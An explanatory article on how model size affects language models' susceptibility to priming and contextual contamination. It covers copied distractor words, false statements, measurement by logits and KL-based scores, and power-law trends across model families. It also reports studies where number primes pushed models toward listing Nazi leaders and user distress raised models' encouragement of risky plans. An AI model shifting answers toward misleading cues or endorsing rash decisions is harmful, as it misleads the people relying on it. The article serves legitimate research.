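# How model capability affects susceptibility to priming and contextual contamination

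## What priming and contextual contamination are in a language model

Priming in a language model is a change in the model's output caused by earlier text, and it can make the answer better or worse. Contextual contamination is priming by material that should have no bearing on the answer, such as a stray sentence, a false claim or the model's own earlier mistake. Researchers have reported such effects since at least 2019. Whether the effects shrink or grow as models become larger and more capable depends on the kind of text.

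### One prompt, with and without a stray sentence

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. After "The capital of Germany is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Berlin". Placing "The water is warm." in front makes "warm" a more likely next word than it was before, an example used in *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026). *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of this effect in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B by putting a true but unrelated sentence before each of many prompts about capital cities. On average, the probability of the right city fell from 0.82 to 0.74, while the probability of the key word from the unrelated sentence rose about 65-fold, from about 0.00002 to about 0.0014. The right city was still far more likely than that word, so a user who saw only the answers would seldom notice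 the change.

Priming sometimes changes a model's top answer. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested BERT-large, an early Google model that fills in blanks. For "Birds can ___", its top choice was "fly", with a log-probability of −0.5, against −2.8 for "talk". (A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability, so zero means certainty and more negative means less likely.) Adding "Talk?" in front raised "talk" to −0.2 and lowered "fly" to −2.5. The size of the effect depends heavily on the word added. On one set of 7,034 facts that BERT-large had completed correctly, adding a random word in front lowered precision by 22 percentage points, while adding a wrong answer that the model already rated as plausible lowered it by 60.

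### How context becomes a probability

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is everything the model has received or written before the next token. In their example, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The program picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again, so later predictions depend partly on the model's own output.

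Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, describe the steps in between. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100. In each layer an operation called self-attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's list. At the end the model produces one raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 30,000 to 250,000 of them. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z(i) is the logit of token i, its probability is

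p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one, so when a stray word gains, other words must lose, even if their own logits stay where they were.

The exponential is also why a large change in logits can leave the answer unchanged. In the capital-city prompts of Niu and colleagues, the average logit of the stray word rose from 3.7 to 9.1, while that of the right city fell from 18.4 to 17.3. The gap between them shrank by almost half, but the model still had almost no chance of choosing the stray word.

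The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, which is easier to handle. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how readily a model reproduces a sentence by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens.

None of these steps removes irrelevant text. Self-attention can give a token very little weight, but the model learns this weighting in training, and learns it imperfectly.

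### Why the same sensitivity helps and harms

A language model must use its context to be useful. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that tokens late in a text are easier to predict than early ones, because there is more text to predict them from. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, gave the name in-context learning to one use of context. A user writes a few worked examples into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues for a much wider definition that covers any use of context that improves later predictions. This includes following an instruction and working out what "it" refers to in "The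 trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big".

Adding text to a prompt can improve a model's answers substantially. In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering* (2022), a 7-billion-parameter model with Google search results in its prompt outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model without them on two sets of questions.

Contamination arises in the same way as priming. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) notes that irrelevant text often has structure of its own, which the model can carry over into its answer. Whether that hurts depends on the prompt. When Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the words "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the top continuations were "love" and "football". When they put "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" in front, the top continuation was "Spanish".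 The added sentence names the wrong language, but it makes clear that the answer should be a language. A model that ignored everything except the answer itself would lose this help.

### Where the word comes from

In psychology, priming means that exposure to one stimulus affects a person's response to a later one, typically without intention. People recognise the word "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "bread". David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt published the classic article on this semantic priming in 1971. Other forms involve the same word twice, or a sentence structure that a speaker has just heard and then uses again. (The well-known failures to replicate priming research, from 2012 on, concerned mostly longer-lasting effects on behaviour, such as age priming. Priming between words is well established.)

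Priming experiments on language models use the same design as those on people, presenting a cue and then checking whether the response changes, but they need a different measure. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, tested both. Forty people sorted words into living and nonliving things, and their average response time fell from 648 milliseconds at the first encounter with a word to 539 at the fourth. For the models, Ren and Wang tracked the difference in log-probability between the right label and the wrong one. Because milliseconds and log-probabilities have no common scale, they compare only whether repetition helps or hinders and whether the effect fades as other words intervene. Niu and colleagues disclaim any implication about human cognition. Calling a model "primed" means only that its output has shifted, and doesn't imply experience or unconscious thought.

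*Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) objects that joining a cue to a test sentence makes text that nobody would write, so a model may react to the oddness as much as to the cue. "Talk? Birds can" is odd in this way. Kassner and Schütze concede that their automatically generated cues are not very natural, but they also give a natural example, in which BERT completes "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of" with "Antioch" instead of the correct "Jerusalem". So oddness cannot explain the whole effect, although it may well inflate some of the numbers.

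### The kinds of cue

A cue, or prime, is the piece of context whose effect an experiment tests. The experiments on language models use six broad kinds.

| Kind of cue | Example | Change that would count as priming |
|---|---|---|
| Copied words or sentences | "Calculator. The capital of Germany is" | "Calculator" becomes a likelier next word (contextual entrainment) |
| Repeated words or structures | "The nurse gave the boy a book", then a new sentence about a gift | The model again writes "gave" + person + thing |
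| Irrelevant detail | A sum about apples that also mentions the grocer's age | The age turns up in the calculation |
| False statements and suggested answers | "The capital of Germany is Munich", or "I think the answer is B" | "Munich" or "B" becomes likelier |
| Mislabelled examples | Glowing film reviews with the label "negative" | The model labels the next glowing review "negative" |
| The model's own errors | A wrong step early in a long calculation | More mistakes in later steps (self-conditioning) |

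These effects overlap. A model can also copy the word "Munich" from a false statement, so a rise in the word's probability does not by itself show how much is due to the claim and how much to the word's presence.

All six differ from what the field usually means by contamination. Brown and colleagues use "data contamination" for test questions that end up in training data, often because the developer has collected much of the web, including the test. A model can then score well by recall. That kind of contamination is stored in the weights and affects every later conversation, whereas contextual contamination is in the prompt or the model's own earlier output and can be removed by deleting the text.

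### Size, training and capability

Developers usually release models in families that share a design and training recipe and differ mainly in size, which is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3, for example, came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Comparing models within a family is the closest outsiders can get to a controlled experiment on size.

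Comparisons across model families provide much weaker evidence. Niu and colleagues report no difference between smaller and larger models, such as GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-13B. But different companies trained those two models on different data, several years apart, and these differences could easily mask an effect of size.

Models in the same family can also differ in training. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruct model is a base model trained further on instructions paired with good responses, and often on human preferences between responses. A thinking model has learned to write out reasoning before it answers. That reasoning becomes part of the context, where it might correct a bad cue or repeat it. These differences can matter as much as size. Ren and Wang tested the 14-billion-parameter base and instruct versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Seeing a word repeatedly made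 the base version better at classifying it and the instruct version worse.

Capability is how well a model performs tasks. Jurafsky and Martin list model size, the amount of training data and the computing power used for training as the main factors behind performance, and note that developers often prefer to train a smaller model for longer. A small recent model can therefore outperform a large older one. The sizes of many commercial models are also not public. *RepLiQA* (2024), which tests how well models answer questions about documents they have not seen before, had to rank some models by name or price, assuming that GPT-4o is larger than GPT-3.5 because it costs more. This is a poor way to measure size, though it may be a fair guess about capability.

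### Two opposing expectations

More capable models may be harder to contaminate because they have stored more facts, which compete with a false or useless sentence. *NanoKnow* (2026) offers some indirect support from nanochat, a family of small open models. The larger models answered more questions correctly from memory, and their scores improved by a smaller proportion when they were given a passage containing the answer. The smaller improvement is partly arithmetic, because a model that already gets half the questions right can at most double its score. The result also doesn't show whether larger models are better at resisting false or useless passages.

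One can argue equally well that more capable models are more susceptible, because they extract more from their context and so everything in it, including useless text, should influence them more. Brown and colleagues found that larger GPT-3 models make "increasingly efficient use of in-context information", and that the benefit of adding examples to the prompt often grew with size. In *RepLiQA*, however, larger models consistently recalled more from memory, but their advantage on unfamiliar documents was uneven, which is a reason for caution about this argument.

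Both arguments can be right because they concern different abilities, so the outcome should depend on the cue. A model can use stored knowledge to reject "The capital of Germany is Munich", but not to reject "Calculator", which makes no claim. Kukreja and colleagues found this split in Cerebras-GPT, a family of seven models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the boost that a false statement gave to the wrong answer fell to about a quarter of its size, while the boost that a random word gave to its own repetition more than doubled. They saw the same two trends in a second family, Pythia. These results show that the two tendencies can coexist, but not which one dominates in current models, because both families are small by present standards and lack the further training that most people's chatbots have had.

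## Measuring a shift and comparing it across model sizes

The same cue can appear to affect large models more than, less than, or as much as small ones, depending on how researchers measure the effect. They can look at the score of a single word, the margin between the right and wrong answers, the probabilities of all possible answers, or the text the model writes.

### Logits and margins

The simplest measure compares a token's logit with and without the cue. Kukreja and colleagues define the change for a token t as

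Δ(t) = z(t | cue, question) − z(t | question),

where z is the logit. A positive value for a wrong answer suggests that the cue has made that answer more likely. It doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same constant k to every logit leaves all probabilities as they were:

exp(z(i) + k) / Σ exp(z(j) + k) = exp(k)·exp(z(i)) / (exp(k)·Σ exp(z(j))) = p(i).

If a cue raised every logit by 3, each token would show a change of 3 and the model would behave exactly as before.

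The difference between two logits avoids this problem, because the constant cancels. For a right answer g and a wrong answer d, the margin is

m = z(g) − z(d) = log(p(g) / p(d)),

which is also the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one. The cue's effect on the margin is Δ(g) − Δ(d).

In the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, false statements raised the right answer's logit by 3.20 on average, but they raised the wrong answer's logit by 9.69. The margin between the two fell from 0.97 to −5.53, which moved the odds from about 2.6 to 1 in favour of the right answer to about 250 to 1 against it. Someone who measured only the right answer's logit would conclude that the false statements had helped.

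A margin compares only two tokens, so it misses a cue that moves the model to a third answer. The change in a token's log-probability takes every other token into account, and adding a constant to all logits doesn't affect it. But a log-probability cannot exceed zero, so a token that already has a probability of 0.95 can gain only about 0.05 in log-probability, while a rare token can gain much more.

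### One cue, two models

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Without a cue, a small model assigns a probability of 0.60 to the right answer and 0.20 to one wrong answer. A large model assigns them 0.95 and 0.01. Suppose a cue raises the wrong answer's logit by 2.0 in both models and leaves all other logits unchanged.

| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.60 → 0.26 | 0.95 → 0.89 |
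| Probability of the wrong answer | 0.20 → 0.65 | 0.01 → 0.07 |
| Log-odds of right against wrong | 1.10 → −0.90 | 4.55 → 2.55 |
| Change in the wrong answer's log-probability | +1.18 | +1.94 |
| Top answer | becomes wrong | stays right |

Only the small model is vulnerable when judged by accuracy, but the log-odds fall by 2.0 in both models. The wrong answer's log-probability rises more in the large model because its probability there starts at 0.01, farther below the maximum of 1.

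Accuracy is the better measure of how often a model will give wrong answers, but log-odds are better for testing whether the cue itself acts more strongly on larger models, because accuracy also depends on how close each model was to changing its answer. A shift in log-odds doesn't automatically shrink when a model becomes more confident, although a shift of 2.0 may not mean the same thing in two different networks.

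### Changes in the whole set of answers

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, propose two scores that cover all possible answers. The persuasion score belongs to a context. For a context c and a question q about some entity, such as a person or a country, it is

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) · log( p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ),

where the sum runs over all answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero if the context changes nothing, and its unit is the nat, the unit of information that comes with natural logarithms.

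The susceptibility score belongs to the question. It averages the persuasion scores over contexts, weighting each by its probability:

χ(q) = Σ p(c) · ψ(c, q).

This average equals the mutual information between context and answer, or how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. It can't exceed the answer's entropy, which is the total uncertainty before the context is known.

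Neither score measures direction, so a context that makes a model surer of the right answer can get the same persuasion score as one that misleads it. Both scores also depend on the model's confidence. In the invented example, the cue has a persuasion score of 0.47 nats in the small model and 0.08 nats in the large one, although the log-odds shift is identical. A fall in susceptibility with size could therefore reflect only the larger models' greater confidence.

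Du and colleagues tested six Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on 122 kinds of factual question. For each kind they took 50 real entities and 50 that GPT-4 had made up, and placed 600 statements in front of the questions. Some statements were plain, some assertive ("Definitely, the capital of…") and some negated. Computing the probability of every possible answer would have taken too much computation, so they used the probabilities of the next token, which cannot distinguish between answers that begin with the same token.

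Some of their results changed with size:

- Statements that named the entity in the question were more persuasive than statements that didn't, in every model and for most kinds of question, and this gap grew with size.
- The smallest model was not significantly more susceptible on made-up entities than on real ones. In larger models the difference generally grew. At 6.9 billion parameters it was significant for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question.
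- On yes-or-no questions, assertive wording added most in the middle of the range, at 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at using context and that larger ones have firmer knowledge.

These comparisons are all within a model. A growing gap between made-up and real entities could mean that larger models are less susceptible on familiar subjects, more susceptible on unfamiliar ones, or both. It doesn't show whether susceptibility as a whole rises or falls with size. The results do suggest that an average over all questions could hide opposite trends for familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

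The persuasion scores also track behaviour only loosely. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, contexts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher scores than other contexts for 59% of open question types, but for only 34% of yes-or-no types.

### Changes in the text

Researchers often can't access the logits of commercial models, so they have to measure the shift from the output text. For questions with fixed answers, they can report the fall in accuracy or the share of answers that change. Free text needs a judge, usually another language model. In *ImplicitMemBench* (2026), for example, a judge rates from 0 to 100 how strongly earlier material influenced a piece of writing.

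A model's ratings are better for comparing conditions than as absolute values. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) had a model rate how strongly replies encouraged a rash decision. Two human coders ranked the replies in a broadly similar order to the model, but their scores were about 24 points higher on the same 100-point scale.

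Researchers can also estimate probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a study of how a model's earlier verdicts affect its next one, used ten repetitions. That is enough to detect a move from 0.2 to 0.6, but not to distinguish 0.01 from 0.001, since both will usually produce zero out of ten, which has no finite log-odds. The method is therefore weakest for confident models, where the choice between accuracy and log-odds matters most.

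### Fitting a trend across sizes

To summarise how an effect E changes with the number of parameters N, researchers often fit a power law, E = a·N^b. Taking logarithms gives

log E = log a + b·log N,

which is a straight line with slope b, so ordinary linear regression can estimate it. A positive b means that the effect grows with size. For false statements in Cerebras-GPT, Kukreja and colleagues estimate b at −0.33, so a model with ten times the parameters has about 0.47 times the effect. Their 95% confidence interval runs from −0.44 to −0.22, which puts the factor anywhere between 0.36 and 0.60.

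A handful of models can establish the direction of a trend within one family. If size made no difference, seven models would fall in the predicted order by chance once in 5,040 times. The chance is one in 24 for four models and one in six for three, so three models provide very little evidence.

The shape of the curve is much harder to establish. The fitted line for false statements predicts that the wrong answer's boost will fall by about 40% between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters. The measured values at 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion were 2.46, 2.77 and 2.30, a net fall of under 7%. The line still fits well overall (R² = 0.93) because the steep decline among the small models dominates the fit. In Pythia the same effect follows a power law almost perfectly up to 12 billion parameters, with no sign of levelling off. So I would not use either fit to predict the effect in a model a hundred times larger.

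Differences in the starting level can also distort a trend across model sizes. For the questions paired with false statements, Kukreja and colleagues' table shows the wrong answers' logit without any context rising from 3.65 in the smallest model to 7.66 at 6.7 billion parameters and 6.19 at 13 billion. This suggests a relation to size, although they write that there is no consistent one. A higher starting level leaves a smaller difference to measure, and it accounts for about a third of the apparent decline in the boost. The decline is still real, because the damage to the margin also shrinks, from 6.50 to 1.07, but nearly all of that reduction happens below 1.3 billion parameters.

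A more basic restriction on power-law fits is that only positive numbers have logarithms. A random word changed the right answer's logit by +0.10 in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model and by −0.21 in the largest, and no power law can cross zero. Changes in the margin were negative at every size, so a power law can be fitted only to their absolute values. The exponent then shows whether the change in margin grows or shrinks with model size, but not which answer benefits.

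Finally, most model families have one training run per size, so an odd result may be due to chance in training. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) avoided this problem by studying 45 very small models, five for each combination of three sizes and three training lengths. Priming tended to be weaker in the larger and longer-trained models.

### What else changes with size

Several other differences between the models in a family can imitate an effect of size.

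| Difference | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | A weak model makes many mistakes with the cue because it makes many without it | Use only questions that every model answers correctly without the cue, and report log-odds |
| Ceilings | An almost certain answer has little room to change visibly | Add harder questions, and group them by each model's own uncertainty |
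| Training data | Larger models may have seen more text | Use a family trained on the same text, or vary size and training length separately |
| Distillation | A small model trained to imitate a large one may inherit its reactions | Compare models trained independently of one another |
| Instruction tuning | Developers may tune each size differently | Test base models, or both versions at every size |
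| Prompt wording | A phrasing may suit one size better than another | Use several phrasings, and a neutral text of the same length |

In Temkit's experiment, earlier verdicts shifted the answers about twice as much on items where the model was uncertain without them. If a larger model is uncertain about fewer items, its average shift will be smaller even if it reacts just as strongly on each of those items.

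Training data is better controlled in Pythia than in Cerebras-GPT, because all Pythia models were trained on the same text. Cerebras-GPT's developer trained larger models on more text, roughly in proportion to their size. Both families show the same two trends, so extra data alone is less likely to explain them.

Distillation also creates a measurement problem. In *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), distilled models put about a tenth as much probability on the answer symbols as instruct models did.

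The paper makes the two comparable by dividing the probability of one answer by the combined probability of both. This ratio depends only on the margin, so it corrects for the missing probability but not for any behaviour the small model has inherited.

Instruction tuning can change the results a lot. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, added statements lowered accuracy by an average of 31.9 percentage points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 9.5 in the instruct version. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing only base models, one smaller and one larger from each of three families. Two sizes per family can't show the shape of a trend, but agreement among the three families would be decent evidence of its direction.

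A neutral text is necessary because adding any text can change the answer. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) measured how biased eight models were after a neutral message and after a biased one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the neutral message lowered the bias score by 0.101, and replacing it with a biased message raised the score by 0.037. Without the neutral message for comparison, the biased message would have seemed to reduce bias by 0.064.

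### Ranking models of unknown size

When a company keeps its models' sizes secret, researchers usually rank the models by product level. Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, for example, run from the cheapest to the most capable. This ranking doesn't show how far apart the models are, so researchers can't fit a power law to it. Benchmark scores provide a numerical scale, and the most relevant score is probably accuracy on the test's own questions without the cue.

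Comparing product tiers can also mean comparing model generations. Shin and colleagues compared GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any difference within these pairs could come from the newer training as easily as from the higher tier.

Models run at the same settings may still reason at different rates. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) set several Claude models to maximum effort and counted how often they reasoned before answering. Opus 4.8 did so on 17.6% of prompts, Opus 5 on 68.3%, Sonnet 5 on 83.1%, and Sonnet 4.6 on 98.8%. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares Claude tiers on a different question, left reasoning off for every model.

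Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, causes a similar problem. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 cannot be run at a temperature of zero, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 can. Comparing each model's results with and without the cue removes much of this problem.

### Tests across commercial tiers

At least four studies from 2026 each ran one test on several tiers or generations of current commercial models. The most direct is Abram's *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026). The prompt showed five examples of someone being asked to think of a number, then asked the model to choose 20 historical or fictional guests for a dinner party. The numbers were random, lucky, or associated with things such as emergencies or extremist groups. Abram ran each of ten conditions 100 times and counted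 the villains, dictators and Nazis on the guest lists.

Haiku 4.5 showed no increase. Sonnet 4.6 showed the largest, and after extremist codes a few of its lists consisted entirely of Nazi leaders. The increase in Opus 4.6 was two to four times smaller than in Sonnet. Abram concludes that vulnerability grows with capability, reasoning that Haiku lacks the cultural associations behind the effect. Asking Haiku what the numbers mean would be a simple way to check whether it does. The conclusion also fits poorly with the middle-tier model showing the largest increase, though Abram suggests that Opus may recognise the examples as irrelevant or have stronger safeguards. Part of Sonnet's reaction was to the odd format, since even lucky numbers made its lists darker.

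Temkit showed models 5 to 50 earlier yes-or-no verdicts on code, online comments or meals, then asked them to judge a new item. The effect was slightly smaller in the higher Claude tiers, but Temkit calls this trend at most suggestive because the difference is within the margin of error. The average score after mostly negative histories was −0.113, which by the paper's formula means fewer "no" answers, yet the text describes it as a pull towards "no". The overall scores also average positive and negative shifts, which partly cancel, so they are a poor measure of how strongly each tier reacts.

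Shin and colleagues told six models about a risky plan, such as leaving a job to write full-time with six months' savings. The facts were the same in every version, but in one the user also expressed distress. Distress raised the models' encouragement by 12.9 points out of 100 compared with an equally long neutral conversation, and the size of the increase had no consistent relation to model tier. Two top-tier models looked robust at first because of cut-off and empty replies, but both proved vulnerable once the researchers collected complete replies.

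*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) asked models to find errors in a text and gave them a misleading count of the errors. When the count was too low, Sonnet 4.6 scored more than twice as high as Haiku 4.5 on an index of sensitivity to the count. Dividing each model's average shift by its variability gives a much smaller gap, with 1.21 for Sonnet and 1.05 for Haiku.

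| Study and measure | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abram: increase in dark figures | Haiku 4.5: none; Sonnet 4.6: largest; Opus 4.6: 2–4 times smaller than Sonnet | not tested | not tested |
| Temkit: standardised shift, ignoring sign | Haiku 4.5: 0.22; Sonnet 4.6: 0.18; Opus 4.6: 0.17 | 4.1 Nano: 0.34; 5.2: 0.17 | 2.5 Flash: 0.18; 2.5 Pro: 0.27 |
| Shin and colleagues: change in encouragement, in points | Sonnet 4.6: +14.8; Opus 4.8: −3.1 (not significant) | 5.4-mini: +10.4; 5.5: +13.2 | 2.5 Flash: +19.8; 3.1 Pro: +22.6 |
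| *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*: sensitivity to a count that is too low | Haiku 4.5: 0.46; Sonnet 4.6: 1.07 | 4o: 0.75; 5.4: 1.93 | 2.5: at most 0.19; 3.1: at most 0.12 |

No single ordering of tiers holds across these tests. Opus moved less than Sonnet in all three tests that included both, although the difference was negligible in Temkit's. Sonnet moved more than Haiku in two of three tests. Gemini Pro moved more than Flash in both tests that compared them. However, Temkit had less data on the Gemini models and could not switch off Pro's reasoning, and Shin and colleagues compared Pro and Flash models from different generations. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) found larger framing effects in three Claude models than in three GPT models, but presents this only as a description of the models tested, because training,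 reasoning settings and capability also differ between the developers.

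## Copying words and sentences from the context

The simplest effect of a cue is that the model repeats it. Once a word has appeared in the context, the model gives it a higher probability of coming next, whether or not it is relevant to the question. Niu and colleagues named this effect contextual entrainment. Measuring it requires access to the model's internal scores, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models.

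### Four kinds of context

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". Researchers put one of four kinds of text before this prompt and track the model's score for the distractor, a wrong word that appears in the added text.

| Context | Text placed in front | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | "Paris" |
| Irrelevant | "Dolphins are mammals." | "mammals" |
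| Random | "Telescope." | "Telescope" |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | "Munich" |

These examples are from Kukreja and colleagues, and the four categories are from Niu and colleagues, who built their prompts from LRE, a collection of facts each with a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa. They drew the random words from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English. In all five models they tested (GPT-2 XL and four versions of Llama), the distractor's score rose in every kind of context. A distractor's probability was typically between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 without the context, and the context could multiply it by 10 to 100.

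A random word such as "telescope" has no connection with capitals, so its meaning cannot explain why it becomes more likely. This is why Niu and colleagues call entrainment "mechanistic". But meaning does affect how strong the effect is. In their experiments, false statements raised the distractor's score much more than true ones did.

The two studies use "counterfactual" somewhat differently. Niu and colleagues put a false statement about one subject before a question about another, for example "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" before a question about the capital of Nigeria. The model can answer correctly without deciding whether the statement is true. In Kukreja and colleagues' examples, the false statement contradicts the correct answer, so copying competes directly with stored knowledge. Niu and colleagues' finding that false statements are especially distracting is therefore compatible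 with Kukreja and colleagues' finding that larger models resist them better.

### Opposite trends with size

Kukreja and colleagues ran about 4.3 million prompts of these four kinds, roughly a million of each, through the seven Cerebras-GPT models. They averaged the rise in the distractor's logit for each model, then fitted a power law to those averages across the seven model sizes.

| Context | Exponent b | Rise in logit, 111M | Rise in logit, 13B | Change according to the fit | Measured change |
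|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −0.330 | 9.69 | 2.30 | 4.8-fold fall | 4.2-fold fall |
| Related | −0.135 | 7.06 | 3.90 | 1.9-fold fall | 1.8-fold fall |
| Irrelevant | +0.091 | 3.02 | 4.61 | 1.5-fold rise | 1.5-fold rise |
| Random | +0.217 | 0.82 | 1.97 | 2.8-fold rise | 2.4-fold rise |

The predicted changes are calculated from the model sizes. The largest model has 117 times as many parameters as the smallest, and 117 to the power of 0.33 is about 4.8. The fit is good for the two middle rows but somewhat overstates the changes in the other two, because the effects level off among the larger models. For random words, most of the increase came between 590 million and 2.7 billion parameters, where the rise in logit grew from 0.87 to 1.76. It was only slightly higher in the next two models, at 1.93 and 1.97.

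The difference in direction is much more certain than the exact exponents. The 95% confidence intervals lie entirely below zero for the two falling effects and entirely above zero for the two rising ones. In Pythia, the exponents had the same signs and the same order: −0.258 for counterfactual statements, −0.089 for related ones, +0.078 for irrelevant ones and +0.156 for random words.

False statements affected even the largest models. At 13 billion parameters, the false answer's logit still rose by 2.30, which multiplies its odds by about ten against any word whose logit stayed the same. A random word's logit rose less in the same model. In the largest Pythia model, the random word gained more than the false answer, 2.78 compared with 2.06.

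A cue can raise all logits together, so the trend should also be checked in the margin between the right answer and the distractor. In Cerebras-GPT, the margin shows the same opposite trends. A random word narrowed it by 0.73 in the smallest model and 2.18 in the largest, and an irrelevant sentence narrowed it by 2.97 and 4.44. False statements narrowed it less in larger models, as the previous section described, and the narrowing from related statements fell from 5.71 to 0.55. This last drop is so large because related statements also helped larger models more. "The capital of France is Paris" shows that the answer should be a city, and such sentences raised the right answer's logit by 1.35 in the smallest model and 3.34 in the largest.

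Kukreja and colleagues summarise their result by calling the largest models "twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens". This is a fair description of the shift but a misleading one of the output. In the smallest model, the average margin between the right answer and a random word fell from 6.27 to 5.54 when the word was added. In the largest it fell from 10.42 to 8.24. With the cue in place, the odds were therefore about 250 to 1 in favour of the right answer in the smallest model and about 3,800 to 1 in the largest. The random word moved the larger model further, but the larger model had started so far ahead that it was still less likely to prefer the random word. (These odds come from averages, which can hide individual prompts where the random word wins.)

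The Pythia figures warrant more caution because the published columns are inconsistent. The change in the margin should equal the change in the right answer's logit minus the change in the false answer's, as it does for Cerebras-GPT. When the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model saw a false statement, the right answer's logit rose by 3.34 and the false answer's by 2.06. The margin should therefore have widened by 1.28, but Kukreja and colleagues report that it narrowed by 0.77. The averages may cover different sets of prompts. Larger models do better on either calculation, but it is unclear whether false statements hurt the largest Pythia model at all.

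All these figures are from the preprint, which covers six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026 has the same main results, but its Pythia range starts at 14 million. The wider range tests the trend better, although a model with 14 million parameters probably knows few of the facts in question, so false statements would rarely conflict with what it knows.

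### Why a larger model might copy more

Kukreja and colleagues suggest that filtering by meaning and mechanical copying are separate behaviours, and that both get stronger as model size increases. The trends fit this account, but the evidence is indirect because the experiment varied only the prompts and the model size and did not examine the models' internal workings.

Better prediction of ordinary text could also produce both trends on its own. A larger model is better at working out that "Paris" belongs with France and not Germany, which is a good reason to discount the word. "Telescope" has no such connection to work out, but in ordinary text a word that appears once often appears again, especially when it stands alone at the top like a title. Raising the probability of "Telescope" may therefore be a reasonable prediction of how such a text continues, and larger models may have learned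 this pattern better.

Older research supports the same conclusion. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) looked for text that large models predict worse than small ones. They used Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data. They replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the word pieces in human-written text with random ones and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to the text. Larger models generally had lower perplexity even on completely random text, although the researchers had expected the noise to reverse the usual advantage of size.

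Xia and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at picking up patterns from the context and continuing them, "even when the context is pure noise". That may be right, but a model could also lower its perplexity by detecting that the text is noise and spreading its probability more evenly over the vocabulary, which would not make any earlier word more likely. The OPT result shows only that larger models adapt better to meaningless context. The later experiments, which tracked one particular word, showed that some of this adaptation is copying.

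### Copying whole sentences

People mostly use language models to write sentences, so a measure based on the next word alone could miss a good deal. Yang Liu and Chenhui Chu, in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, asked how much more readily a model repeats a whole sentence once it has appeared in the prompt. For a context sentence c with L tokens and a question q, their measure is

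E = (1/L) Σ [ log p(cᵢ | c, q, c₁…cᵢ₋₁) − log p(cᵢ | q, c₁…cᵢ₋₁) ].

The first term is the log-probability of each token of the sentence when the prompt contains both the sentence and the question. The second is the same log-probability with the sentence removed from the prompt. In both cases the researchers feed the model the sentence one token at a time as if it were the answer, so the model never has to generate it. Dividing by L keeps long sentences from counting more than short ones.

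Liu and Chu tested 26 models from seven families, but their results on size come from 20 models in four of these families: Llama-2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion) and Gemma-3 (1 to 27 billion). Some prompts used LRE, such as "Paris is part of France. Which country is Tokyo in?" Others used the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. A survey prompt might contain an argument for preferring neighbours with the same language and customs, followed by a question about how important family is.

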